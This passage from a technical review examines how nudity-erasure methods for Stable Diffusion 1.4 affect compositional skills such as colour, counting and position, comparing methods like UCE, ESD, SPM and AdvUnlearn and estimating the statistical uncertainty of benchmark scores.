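If the first factor falls by 37% and the second stays the same, so does the share of correct pictures fall by 37%. The observed losses of 29% in colour and 41% in position are roughly that size. Erasure may therefore have made the models leave out objects without much separately damaging their ability to colour or place the objects that remain. This argument is rough because the two benchmarks use different prompts and Koma and colleagues ran fewer versions on GenEval. To settle the question, researchers would have to score colour and position only on pictures that contain both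 objects.

The counting score has a similar ambiguity, because half of the credit is for showing each kind of object at all. A version that leaves out some kinds of object loses points even if its counts for the rest are as accurate as before.

Position scores may also reflect a weakened ability to draw people, because many of the prompts mention people, even after prompts that name nudity are left out. Huang and colleagues wrote the left, right, top and bottom prompts in pairs, with the two nouns swapped, so a version that can no longer draw a girl fails both prompts in any pair that mentions one.

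The averages also depend heavily on three versions that came close to collapse, those made with SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff. If each of these lost, say, 90% of its colour score, the average loss of 29% over all 17 versions would mean an average loss of about 16% for the other 14. Someone choosing among the better methods can expect less damage than the averages suggest.

Shape is the exception, because some erased versions appear to improve on it. However, the comparison uses a base score of 0.326 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.358 for the same model in the original benchmark. An erased version could score almost 10% above the lower figure and still do no better than the unerased model did in that benchmark. The automatic scorer also agrees with people less on shape than on any other attribute, so these gains are weak evidence that erasure improves the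 model.

### Losses by method

The differences between methods are much larger than the differences between skills. The table lists the versions from least to most damaged. Within a group, versions without a number are in no particular order.

| Method | How it erases | Effect on compositional skill |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Fine-tunes the model against both drawing the target and editing it into existing pictures | No average loss |
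| UCE | Computes new cross-attention matrices from a formula | Close to the base model |
| SPM | Trains a small added module | Close to the base model |
| ResAlign-s | Fine-tunes the model so that later training does not bring the target back | 6% loss on T2I-CompBench++ |
| MACE | Combines a closed-form edit with adapters | 17% loss |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tunes the model against prompts designed to bring the target back | 37% loss on one benchmark, 10% on the other |
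| SalUn | Fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the target | Near collapse |
| Scissorhands | Resets the weights most sensitive to the unwanted data, then retrains | Near collapse |
| EraseDiff | Trains the model to fail at removing noise from unwanted pictures | Near collapse |

Koma and colleagues also compared sample pictures. They gave every method the same random seed for a given prompt, so differences between the pictures came from the erasure and not from the starting noise. ACE and SPM kept the structure of the scene. EraseDiff and SalUn sometimes left out objects and sometimes drew nearly the same scene for different prompts, even though the seed also changed. This is called mode collapse. A model in that state fails at counting and colour because it has largely stopped responding to the prompt, so its low scores don't measure those skills in particular.

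The choice of benchmark can greatly affect how a method ranks. The same AdvUnlearn model loses 37% on one benchmark and 10% on the other. The 10% loss alone would put it among the gentler methods, but at 37% it ranks well behind MACE.

The benchmarks' different prompts and scoring rules could produce such a gap. For example, much of GenEval's total comes from single objects, whereas T2I-CompBench++ prompts nearly always include several things. The overall scores do not show which difference matters most for AdvUnlearn.

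Other evidence suggests that AdvUnlearn does weaken the link between prompt and picture. In tests by Li and colleagues, its CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions was 29.01, the lowest of the six erased models they compared. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 31.17.

### Harmless versions of unsafe prompts

The prompts in T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval are mostly about things far removed from nudity, such as benches, bananas and suitcases. The I2P prompts are a closer test because the original versions tended to produce unsafe pictures. They were rewritten to be harmless, so a good erased model should follow them as well as the base model does.

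ResAlign-s scored 41% below the base model here, although it had lost only 6% on T2I-CompBench++. An erased model can therefore keep nearly all its skill with everyday objects and still fail at permissible requests close to the erased concept.

The result is more surprising in view of how carefully ResAlign's designers tried to preserve other abilities. Li and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of earlier methods, whose effect wears off when someone later fine-tunes the erased model, even on harmless pictures. ResAlign chooses weights $\theta$ that minimise

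$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

The first term, $L_{\text{harm}}$, is the negative of the model's noise-prediction error on unsafe pictures, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. $R$ is the squared difference between the noise predictions of the new model and the base model on a set of preservation prompts. In the last term, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the model's weights after a simulated round of later fine-tuning, and the bracket measures how much unsafe ability that round would restore. Training includes many such rounds, with randomly chosen data, learning rates, optimisers and numbers of steps. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of these aims.

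The method looked excellent in their own tests. The table gives the share of I2P pictures in which the detector found sexual content, before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures from the DreamBench++ dataset.

| Model | Sexual content | After harmless fine-tuning | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | not tested | 16.90 | 31.17 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 16.88 | 30.26 |
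| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 18.31 | 29.01 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 18.18 | 31.03 |

ResAlign erased the most, kept its erasure best and had a CLIP score almost equal to the base model's. It could still learn new subjects. After training on photographs of one dog, it produced pictures that resembled the dog nearly as closely as the base model's did (a similarity of 0.947 against 0.953).

None of these tests used prompts for harmless pictures close to the target. The preservation term $R$ protects behaviour on the preservation prompts, and COCO captions and photographs of dogs may be much more like those prompts than the rewritten I2P prompts are. The 6% loss on T2I-CompBench++ is consistent with the good results in the table, but the 41% loss shows a weakness that the other tests could not have found. The two losses come from different scoring systems, so their sizes are not directly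 comparable, but the 41% loss is too large to dismiss.

### Is there a consistent trade-off?

Koma and colleagues conclude that erasure and composition consistently trade off. They say that methods that erase strongly often damage attribute binding, spatial relations and counting, and that methods that preserve these skills often fail to erase robustly. If this were a general rule, anyone who wanted a safe model would have to accept a less capable one.

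The paper's results include a clear exception to the trade-off between erasing nudity and keeping compositional skill. ACE has an unlearning accuracy of 99.5%, which means that one prompt in 200 still produced nudity, and it has no average loss in compositional skill. MACE erases less nudity and loses 17% of its compositional skill, so ACE is better on both measures.

Across all 17 versions, stronger erasure tends weakly to go with a larger loss on T2I-CompBench++. The rank correlation between unlearning accuracy and this loss is about 0.35. Two unrelated rankings of 17 versions would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the versions are variants of the same method.

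Even this weak correlation may partly reflect broken models. A generator that can no longer draw a recognisable person will not draw a naked one, so it can get a high unlearning accuracy and a very low composition score. Such a model provides little evidence of how much careful removal of nudity harms a generator's other skills.

However, the measure of erasure has a problem, which works in the claim's favour. UCE scored 93.5% on unlearning accuracy, so 13 of the 200 prompts still produced nudity. Because it also preserved composition well, UCE looks like another exception to the trade-off. Moon and colleagues got a very different result with their own prompts. They repeated each test five times on their category of unsafe content and also tried prompts designed to defeat the erasure. The last column gives the share of pictures that correctly showed concepts close to the target.

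| Model | Target shown | Target shown under attack | Nearby concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.7% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| UCE | 60.4% | 77.6% | 55.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 43.9% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| ESD | 34.4% | 47.9% | 12.7% |
| MACE | 34.2% | 35.8% | 12.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34.0% | 49.6% | 52.7% |
| Selective Amnesia | 33.0% | 45.0% | 10.2% |
| Receler | 27.1% | 36.5% | 30.6% |

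Here UCE erases very little, reducing the share of pictures that show the target from 64.7% to 60.4%, a cut of about 7%. On the 200 I2P prompts, UCE failed 13 times. If the base model showed nudity for 36% of those prompts, as it did for Li and colleagues, that would be a cut of about 82%.

The unsafe category may be wider than nudity, which could explain part of the difference. But the base model also generates the target much more often on these prompts, which suggests that they describe it more directly. If so, I2P is too easy a test. On the harder test, UCE fits the trade-off well, since it preserves composition because it changes very little.

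Safe Latent Diffusion, a guidance method, is a strong counterexample in the same table. It reduces the target about as much as ESD and MACE do, but still draws nearby concepts correctly in 52.7% of pictures, compared with under 13% for ESD and MACE. MACE holds up better under attack than Safe Latent Diffusion, so some of its damage to nearby concepts may be a tradeoff for robustness. That tradeoff doesn't explain the damage from ESD, whose result under attack is almost the same as that of Safe Latent Diffusion.

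Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between stronger erasure and greater loss of nearby concepts is 0.5. That is somewhat higher than in the larger study, but seven methods are too few to distinguish it from chance. It also measures loss of nearby concepts, not of the ability to count or place objects, so it is a related test rather than a replication.

A third comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) built a software library that runs the same tests on twelve erasure methods, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They too report significant trade-offs between erasure and quality. Their public *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* includes TIFA, which scores a picture by asking a VQA model questions about it. SAFREE has the best TIFA score, 0.40, and leaves nudity in 16% of its I2P pictures. TraSCE, another method that steers generation,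 leaves none and scores zero on TIFA. Across all twelve methods, the rank correlation between remaining nudity and TIFA score is only about 0.23.

The samples behind these figures seem to be tiny. Every TIFA score on the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* is a multiple of one fifteenth after rounding, and every I2P result is a multiple of one fiftieth, which suggests about 15 and 50 test items. The leaderboard has no row for the base model, so readers can compare the erased models but can't tell how much any of them lost. UCE leaves nudity in 6% of I2P pictures, almost the same as the 6.5% that Koma and colleagues found. This agreement makes it more likely that the poor result from Moon and colleagues is due to the harder prompts rather than a faulty copy of the method.

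The comparison also shows that the same method can behave differently from one trained version to another. On the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, ESD has a CLIP score of 21.36, far below AdvUnlearn's 25.83. Li and colleagues found the reverse order, with 30.26 for ESD and 29.01 for AdvUnlearn. Differences in how each group computed the score may explain the different absolute values, but would not normally reverse the order. ESD can modify different parts of the U-Net, and the settings for a given run determine how much of the network changes. A result for "ESD" or "MACE" therefore applies to one trained version of the model, and different settings could change the amount of damage or produce a result that does not fit the supposed trade-off at all.

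## Why do some erasure methods keep composition while others lose it?

In tests on models with nudity erased, UCE, SPM and ACE kept roughly the compositional skill of Stable Diffusion 1.4. SalUn lost about half of it on T2I-CompBench++ and 70% on GenEval, and EraseDiff lost more than 80% on both. The methods' designs suggest some reasons. A few methods change a small part of the model, while others change almost all of it. Some also include a term or a switch that protects other prompts, but ESD, one of the oldest, does not.

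### Edits computed from a formula: UCE and RECE

UCE changes only the matrices that turn prompt tokens into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put this at 2.23% of the U-Net's weights, against 94.65% for ESD. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises, in slightly simplified notation,

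$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

$E$ holds the embeddings of the target concepts, and $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each one. Nudity is replaced with the empty prompt, and a painter's name with "art". $P$ is the retain set. The last term keeps the whole matrix close to its old values. This objective has an exact solution, so the edit takes about a second on one graphics card, compared with about an hour for ESD.

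The solution also shows what happens to every other word. With a single target $c$, the output for any token $d$ changes by

$$\left(W^{\text{old}}c^* - W^{\text{old}}c\right)\left(c^{T}M^{-1}d\right), \qquad M = cc^{T} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^{T} + \lambda I$$

The first bracket is the shift from the target's old output to its replacement, which is the same for every token. The second bracket is a single number, the share of that shift that $d$ receives. It is large for words similar to the target and smaller for words in the retain set. The table gives the shares for unit-length embeddings, using cosine similarity and $\lambda = 0.1$.

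| Similarity of the other word to the target | In the retain set? | Share of the push on the target | Share on the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | yes | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Protecting a word unlike the target barely weakens the erasure. Protecting a close neighbour cuts the side effect from 0.82 to 0.23 but weakens the erasure more. Words such as "three" or "left" are seldom in a retain set, so their survival depends mostly on how unlike the target they are. This calculation is simpler than real prompts, where CLIP's embedding of a word also depends on the words around it.

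A single edit of this kind does little harm. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, with no explicit retain set. An image classifier recognised 79.8% of the pictures of the other nine kinds, against 78.2% for the base model and 63.2% for ESD. The harm grows with the number of edits. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.32 before erasure to 30.08 after erasing 100 painters and 21.06 after erasing 500, even though the retain set contained the remaining painters from a list of 1,000.

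UCE is easy to get around, however. After the edit the word "nudity" gives the same output as an empty prompt, but some other embedding may give the output that "nudity" used to give. RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, finds that embedding $c'$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2 + \mu\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

where $i$ runs over the key and value matrices. It then erases $c'$ with UCE's formula and repeats the search, for three rounds in the case of nudity. On 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the base model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

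The repeated edits can spread further than the first one because $c'$ need not correspond to any real word and may overlap with embeddings that ordinary prompts use. Gong and colleagues found that without the second term, the model drew unrelated things poorly. The term makes $c'$ shorter, and a shorter vector causes a smaller edit. Raising $\mu$ improved the CLIP score and kept pictures closer to the originals. The embeddings found after the third round no longer produced nudity, so further rounds would have harmed other pictures without erasing anything more.

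RECE starts from UCE's edit, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much the extra rounds harm composition. Koma and colleagues report a colour score of 0.351 for UCE and 0.314 for RECE, and texture scores of 0.420 and 0.324. Counting scores barely differed (0.430 and 0.434), while unlearning accuracy rose from 93.5% to 97.5%. The study tested only one model for each method, but most other pairs of methods in it differ in far more than the extra rounds.

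An erasure method can use a closed-form formula and still damage composition. MACE, which lost 17% of its compositional skill, trains a separate adapter for each concept and then fuses the adapters in a closed-form step. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes closed-form methods as efficient but uneven in how well they isolate the target. Newer designs try to confine the edit more tightly. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a closed-form update to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zeros. *ACE* (2025) uses null-space projection, which restricts a change to directions that have no effect on chosen inputs. This method is unrelated to the ACE in Koma and colleagues' study.

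### An adapter that responds to the prompt: SPM

SPM leaves every original weight alone and adds a very small module to the model's layers. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, write the output of a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$ as

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^{T}x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ is a fixed correction that suppresses the target, and the number $v_{\text{reg}}^{T}x$ sets its strength for each input. During training, one loss term redirects the target to a substitute and another keeps the model's noise predictions unchanged for other concepts. The program picks those other concepts at random, with a probability proportional to

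$$\left(1 - |\cos(c, c_{\text{tar}})|\right)^{\alpha}$$

Concepts far from the target $c_{\text{tar}}$ therefore appear most often. Close neighbours get less protection by design, since synonyms of the target should disappear too.

As a second safeguard, SPM multiplies the adapter's correction during image generation by a factor $\gamma$, the larger of two numbers: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target, and the share of the target's tokens that appear in the prompt. A prompt that ends "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to the target "Van Gogh", but it contains both words of the name, so the adapter works at full strength. "A green banana and a brown dog" shares no words with the target "nudity" and has low similarity to it, so the adapter is nearly off.

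SPM's adapter stays weak when the prompt doesn't closely match the target concept, which largely explains why SPM keeps composition and also why it erases so little. A prompt can lead to a naked figure without naming one, and the adapter then has little effect. Koma and colleagues measured an unlearning accuracy of 59% for SPM on 200 I2P prompts, compared with 0% for the unmodified model. That 0% is a more direct baseline than the 36% of pictures with sexual content that Li and colleagues found on a wider set of prompts. Chen and colleagues tested SPM on four sets of prompts for nudity, violence and horror, where it reduced unsafe pictures by only 5.5%. They too attribute this to the step that compares the prompt with the target. SPM's good scores on benches and bananas are therefore partly a result of its weak erasure.

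Using a small module does not guarantee that a model keeps composition. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) also trains a lightweight eraser, with a regularisation term meant to spare other content, but adds adversarial prompts designed to bring the target back. In Koma and colleagues' test, Receler erased far more than SPM (95% for Receler) but lost about 7% on T2I-CompBench++, where SPM lost nothing.

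### Fine-tuning: ESD, ACE, AdvUnlearn, SalUn and EraseDiff

ESD continues the model's training with a frozen copy of the base model as its teacher. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, give its loss as

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

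Here $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights and $\theta$ the new ones. The bracketed term is the direction in which the word $c$ normally steers the image, and ESD trains the model to go the opposite way, with strength $\eta$. No other prompt appears in the loss, so the weights can change in any way that meets this one objective. Lyu and colleagues warn that this can leave a model that generates arbitrary images. When ESD erased nudity, its score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by about 10%, a moderate loss.

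Anti-Editing Concept Erasure (ACE) extends this kind of guidance. *ACE* (2025) points out that people can also create unwanted content by editing an existing picture, so the method builds erasure into the prediction for the empty prompt as well as the prediction for the target. Classifier-free guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction in every picture, including one of a banana and a dog, so ACE changes something that all prompts rely on. It still had no average loss in composition. Because the edit is not narrow, composition must be protected by the way ACE's training limits the effect on other content.

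AdvUnlearn instead trains the text encoder. It repeatedly searches for prompts that bring back the erased concept and trains against them, while a retain loss keeps the model's behaviour steady on other prompts, by default COCO captions. Every prompt passes through the text encoder before it reaches the U-Net, so a change to the encoder can affect any word at every cross-attention layer. Koma and colleagues report that AdvUnlearn often ignores the first objects in a prompt that names several.

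That fault explains much of the gap between AdvUnlearn's 37% loss on T2I-CompBench++ and its 10% loss on GenEval. GenEval's colour and counting prompts each name one kind of object, and AdvUnlearn lost only 8% on both. It lost 43% on GenEval's two-object task and about 50% on colour and counting in T2I-CompBench++, where prompts usually name several things.

AdvUnlearn may also lose things that commonly appear with the target. Kim and colleagues prompted nudity-erased models for pictures of people and used CLIP to choose the best label from "person" and 80 COCO object names. "Person" came first for 97% of the base model's pictures and 36% of AdvUnlearn's. The size of this loss is uncertain because AdvUnlearn scored highest of all the models compared when SigLIP was used instead of CLIP. The paper's text, however, describes AdvUnlearn as the weakest under both CLIP and SigLIP.

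SalUn first finds the weights that respond most to unsafe pictures, then trains those weights to associate prompts for the target concept with safe pictures. Everything in the unsafe pictures affects which weights it chooses, including the harmless content. Chen and colleagues found that SalUn suppressed feet, armpits and bellies more than breasts, buttocks and genitals, and concluded that the model had come to treat the whole body as nudity.

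EraseDiff trains the model to fail on unwanted pictures, but these also contain walls, furniture and ordinary poses, so the training could easily damage much else. The sample pictures in Koma and colleagues' study are consistent with such broad damage. Models treated with SalUn often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and those treated with EraseDiff placed a generic figure in the middle regardless of the position specified in the prompt.

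SalUn and EraseDiff do not always cause a general collapse. When the target was the tench, a freshwater fish, Kim and colleagues found almost no tench left in either model's pictures, while CLIP scores on COCO captions stayed close to the base model's (0.315 for SalUn and 0.312 for EraseDiff, against 0.314). Both models could also still draw fresh water. Removing nudity may affect much more of what a model draws, because bodies appear in far more pictures than tench do. The training settings may also have differed between the two studies. The tench tests did not measure counting or position, so the models may still have lost some ability to compose scenes.

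### The shared cross-attention explanation

Koma and colleagues trace all these losses to the cross-attention weights that objects, attributes and positions share. In the example of the green banana and the brown dog, the colours are right only if the locations that form the banana attend more to "green" than to "brown". Because of the softmax, more attention to one word leaves less for the others, so an edit aimed at one word could disturb the way the model combines others.

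Suppose that at one location on the banana the comparison gives 2.0 for "green" and 1.5 for "brown". The softmax then gives "green" 62% of the weight shared by the two words. If an edit to the key matrix happens to lower the score for "green" to 1.4, its share falls to 48% and brown becomes the stronger colour. Both words keep their meaning, and a prompt for a green banana alone would still work because it contains no other colour. This fits the finding that models can still draw single objects after erasure but do worse on pairs.

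Several results support a broad version of this idea. UCE and RECE change only the key and value matrices, and the extra rounds in RECE coincide with lower colour and texture scores. UCE also collapses after hundreds of edits, which suggests that concepts interfere with each other in the same weights. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) reports a stranger sign of entanglement, which is that the words "rhodesian" and "birth" activate explicit content in the model although neither is related to nudity.

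The narrow version, that the damage is mainly in the cross-attention weights, does not fit the evidence so well. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder and loses far more composition than UCE, which edits cross-attention directly. The two versions of ESD allow a more controlled comparison. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the rest of the U-Net. If changing cross-attention were the main cause of the damage, ESD-x should do more harm. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with both versions and compared their pictures for ordinary captions with the base model's, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look.

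| Version | Part of the U-Net it changes | LPIPS from the base model (lower is closer) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 0.12 | 31.26 |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 0.18 | 30.81 |
| ESD-u | Everything except cross-attention | 0.23 | 30.45 |

ESD-u did the most harm on both measures. Chen and colleagues also found that ESD-u had a lower CLIP score than ESD-x (24.70 versus 25.11). Concepts evidently share parts of the text encoder and the rest of the U-Net too, and the size of the change may matter as much as its location.

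Koma and colleagues infer from their rankings that localised edits preserve composition better, but they did not test this directly, and the ranked methods also differ in their losses, retain sets and strength of erasure. SPM, for example, is localised, but it also scales down its own edit and erases little. A direct test would apply one method to one target, vary only the layers it trains, then measure performance on two-object prompts and inspect the attention weights. The ESD comparison comes close, but it uses LPIPS and CLIP score, which do not show whether the colours are on the right objects.

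### Changing the strength of the edit

The strength of erasure is easier to isolate than its location, because many methods have a setting for it. Koma and colleagues report compositional scores for two versions of ResAlign, one tuned for safety (ResAlign-s) and one for utility (ResAlign-u). Both removed nudity on all 200 test prompts. ResAlign-u lost 3% on T2I-CompBench++ and 11% on harmless versions of the unsafe prompts, while ResAlign-s lost 6% and 41%. The stricter setting erased no more nudity on this test and did much more damage on harmless prompts close to the erased concept. It may still resist attacks or later fine-tuning better, which the 200 prompts don't measure.

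Other experiments vary erasure strength without testing composition. Chen and colleagues ran Safe Latent Diffusion at three strengths and found a similar pattern, although the method changes no weights, so the shared-weights explanation doesn't apply to it in the same form. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the reduction in unsafe pictures rose from 58% to 92%, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.47 to 23.75.

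How a method describes the target also matters. Pham and colleagues described a person to be erased with whole scenes, such as a named actor waving. This helped methods that train on noise predictions, but methods that edit cross-attention tended to erase the waving too, because the encoder had blended it into the embedding. They therefore mixed only a little context into the target's embedding when using UCE to erase ten celebrities. Raising the share of context from 0.1% to 10% hardly improved the erasure, but a score for how well the model still drew other celebrities fell from 24.4 to 13.1.

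### Adding related concepts to the retain set

If erasing a concept also affects related ones, an obvious remedy is to add those related concepts to the retain set. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Erasing More Than Intended?* with EraseBench, their benchmark of over 100 concepts for testing how erasure affects concepts related to the target. They erased "cat" from Stable Diffusion and added related animals, such as the tiger and the panther, to the retain set one by one.

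Protecting related animals while erasing "cat" helped prompts for those animals produce recognisable pictures more often, but distortions remained and quality stayed below that of the base model. Adding unrelated things, such as a house or a boat, to the protected set did not prevent the distortions. The more related animals were protected, the more of the cat reappeared in pictures for "cat".

UCE's formula shows why this could happen. In the earlier calculation, protecting a word with a similarity of 0.9 to the target reduced the push on the target from 0.91 to 0.73, and protecting more words that similar would reduce it further. Amara and colleagues illustrate the effect with sample pictures, so its size is unclear. Protecting a word such as "three" should weaken the erasure of "cat" less than protecting "tiger" does, because "three" is much less similar to "cat". Their experiment does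 not test this, since it looked at neighbours of the target and not at counting or position.

Choosing a better replacement for the target helped less. Amara and colleagues erased Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" as the replacement and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", and the models still had trouble drawing related concepts. Erasing a target together with its synonyms worked better. Related concepts scored 78.3% for freedom from visible distortions after this kind of erasure, compared with 71.9% after erasing the target alone and 71.4% after erasing it together with unrelated concepts.

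The choice of words in the retain set can also affect how easily an attacker recovers the target. Kim and colleagues' ReCARE method collects words that CLIP associates with pictures of the target, then discards those too close to it, such as "naked", and those with no useful connection, such as the name "Scarlett". This should leave harmless words associated with the target, such as "person". An attack that learns a new token for nudity succeeded 11% of the time with the filtered list and 27% with the unfiltered one. The model drew a recognisable person in 94% of the test pictures with the filtered list and 88% with the unfiltered one. The experiment shows that a longer retain set can be worse on both measures, but it does not separate the list's two effects, because ReCARE uses it both to protect other concepts and to steer the erasure.

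## How far can a change in a GenEval score be trusted?

An erased model can score lower on GenEval than its base model without having lost any skill, because the score also depends on chance and on how the researchers ran the test. Conversely, training on prompts like GenEval's can raise the score and hide a loss of skill. Chance matters most on the position task, where correct pictures are rare. Koma and colleagues report a position score of 0.033 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The task has 100 prompts with four pictures each, so the base model got 13 of 400 pictures right. SPM's reported gain of 7.7% is therefore one more correct picture than the base model, and ACE's loss of 15.4% is two fewer.

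### How much of a change could be chance?

Koma and colleagues report no error bars, but readers can estimate them because every GenEval picture either passes or fails. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent pictures is correct, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited number of pictures would give. For the base model's position score, it is 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 5.5%, or 8 to 22 correct pictures out of 400. Nine of the twelve erased versions scored within that range.

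The table repeats the calculation for the study's five tasks. The last column shows how far an erased model's score must fall for a comparison to detect the loss 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

| Task | Pictures | Correct, base model | Standard error | Detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 320 | 296 (92.5%) | 1.5 points | 7 points |
| Two objects | 396 | 139 (35.1%) | 2.4 points | 9 points |
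| Colours | 376 | 266 (70.7%) | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| Counting | 320 | 90 (28.1%) | 2.5 points | 9 points |
| Position | 400 | 13 (3.3%) | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

Because of the floor effect, a model would have to drop from 13 correct position pictures to about two before the change could be trusted. UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and SalUn all got exactly eight position pictures right, a loss of 38.5% each, but UCE drew both objects in 106 of the 396 two-object pictures and SalUn in only 14. So the position score does not separate a model that works fairly well from one that has nearly collapsed.

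Two-object prompts are much more informative. ESD fell from 139 correct pictures to 95, or from 0.351 to 0.240. The standard error of the difference combines those of the two scores:

$$\sqrt{0.0240^2 + 0.0215^2} \approx 0.032$$

ESD's GenEval score fell by 0.111, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the loss is almost certainly real. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.17.

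After erasure with UCE, the model produced 33 fewer correct two-object pictures than the base model, a fall of 8.3 points or 2.5 standard errors. It probably lost some of this skill, although its average over all tasks stayed close to the base model's. SPM's loss of 11 pictures on the same task and its 10% gain in counting are each only 0.8 standard errors. Twelve methods and five tasks give 60 comparisons, of which about three would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if erasure changed nothing. This slightly weakens the evidence that UCE caused a loss, but hardly affects the evidence that ESD did.

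### How many pictures would be enough?

Suppose an erased model's true position score is 2% and the base model's is 3.25%, which correspond to 8 and 13 correct pictures in 400. The number of pictures each model must draw for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0510}{0.0125^2} \approx 2{,}560$$

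The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. GenEval's standard procedure generates 400 pictures, so researchers would need roughly six times as many, or about 26 per prompt.

Drawing more pictures for the same prompts has a limit, however. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why for language models, and the argument carries over to image generators. Let $x$ be a model's true success rate on a prompt and $\sigma^2$ the variance due to luck on that prompt. With $m$ prompts and $K$ pictures for each, the variance of the average score is

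$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Generating more pictures per prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance halves when the number of answers per question rises from one to four, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Researchers who want to measure position skill in general would do better to add new prompts. The first term drops out only if they want to measure skill on just GenEval's own 100 prompts.

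The four pictures for a prompt are also not independent. A model that can draw a book and a laptop once will often do so again. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this by treating each group of related answers as a unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. With four pictures per prompt, the clustered error can be at most twice the ordinary one. If the correlation between pictures for the same prompt were 0.3, the standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large, and ESD's two-object loss would be 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.5.

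Comparing the two models prompt by prompt recovers much of this precision. If $A$ and $B$ are the average scores of the base and erased models,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Both models tend to find the same prompts hard, so the covariance is positive and part of the noise cancels. When the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

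If both models draw each picture from the same random seed, researchers can also compare them picture by picture. In the best case, the erased model would keep eight of the base model's 13 correct position pictures, lose five and gain none. Pairing would then reduce the required number from about 2,560 to about 630, which is still more than 400. If the erased model also got some new pictures right, the number would be higher. Koma and colleagues' tables contain only averages, so readers cannot make a paired comparison themselves.

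An erasure study could check how large the noise is by running the base model twice with different seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. The check matters because, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

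T2I-CompBench++ gives firmer evidence on position because its standard procedure uses 3,000 pictures per category. UCE's score for 2D position on this benchmark fell from 0.117 to 0.092. If Koma and colleagues followed that procedure, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.006, ignoring clustering, and the fall is about three standard errors of the difference. But every ten pictures share a prompt, and this clustering could make the true error considerably larger.

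### Different scores for the same base model

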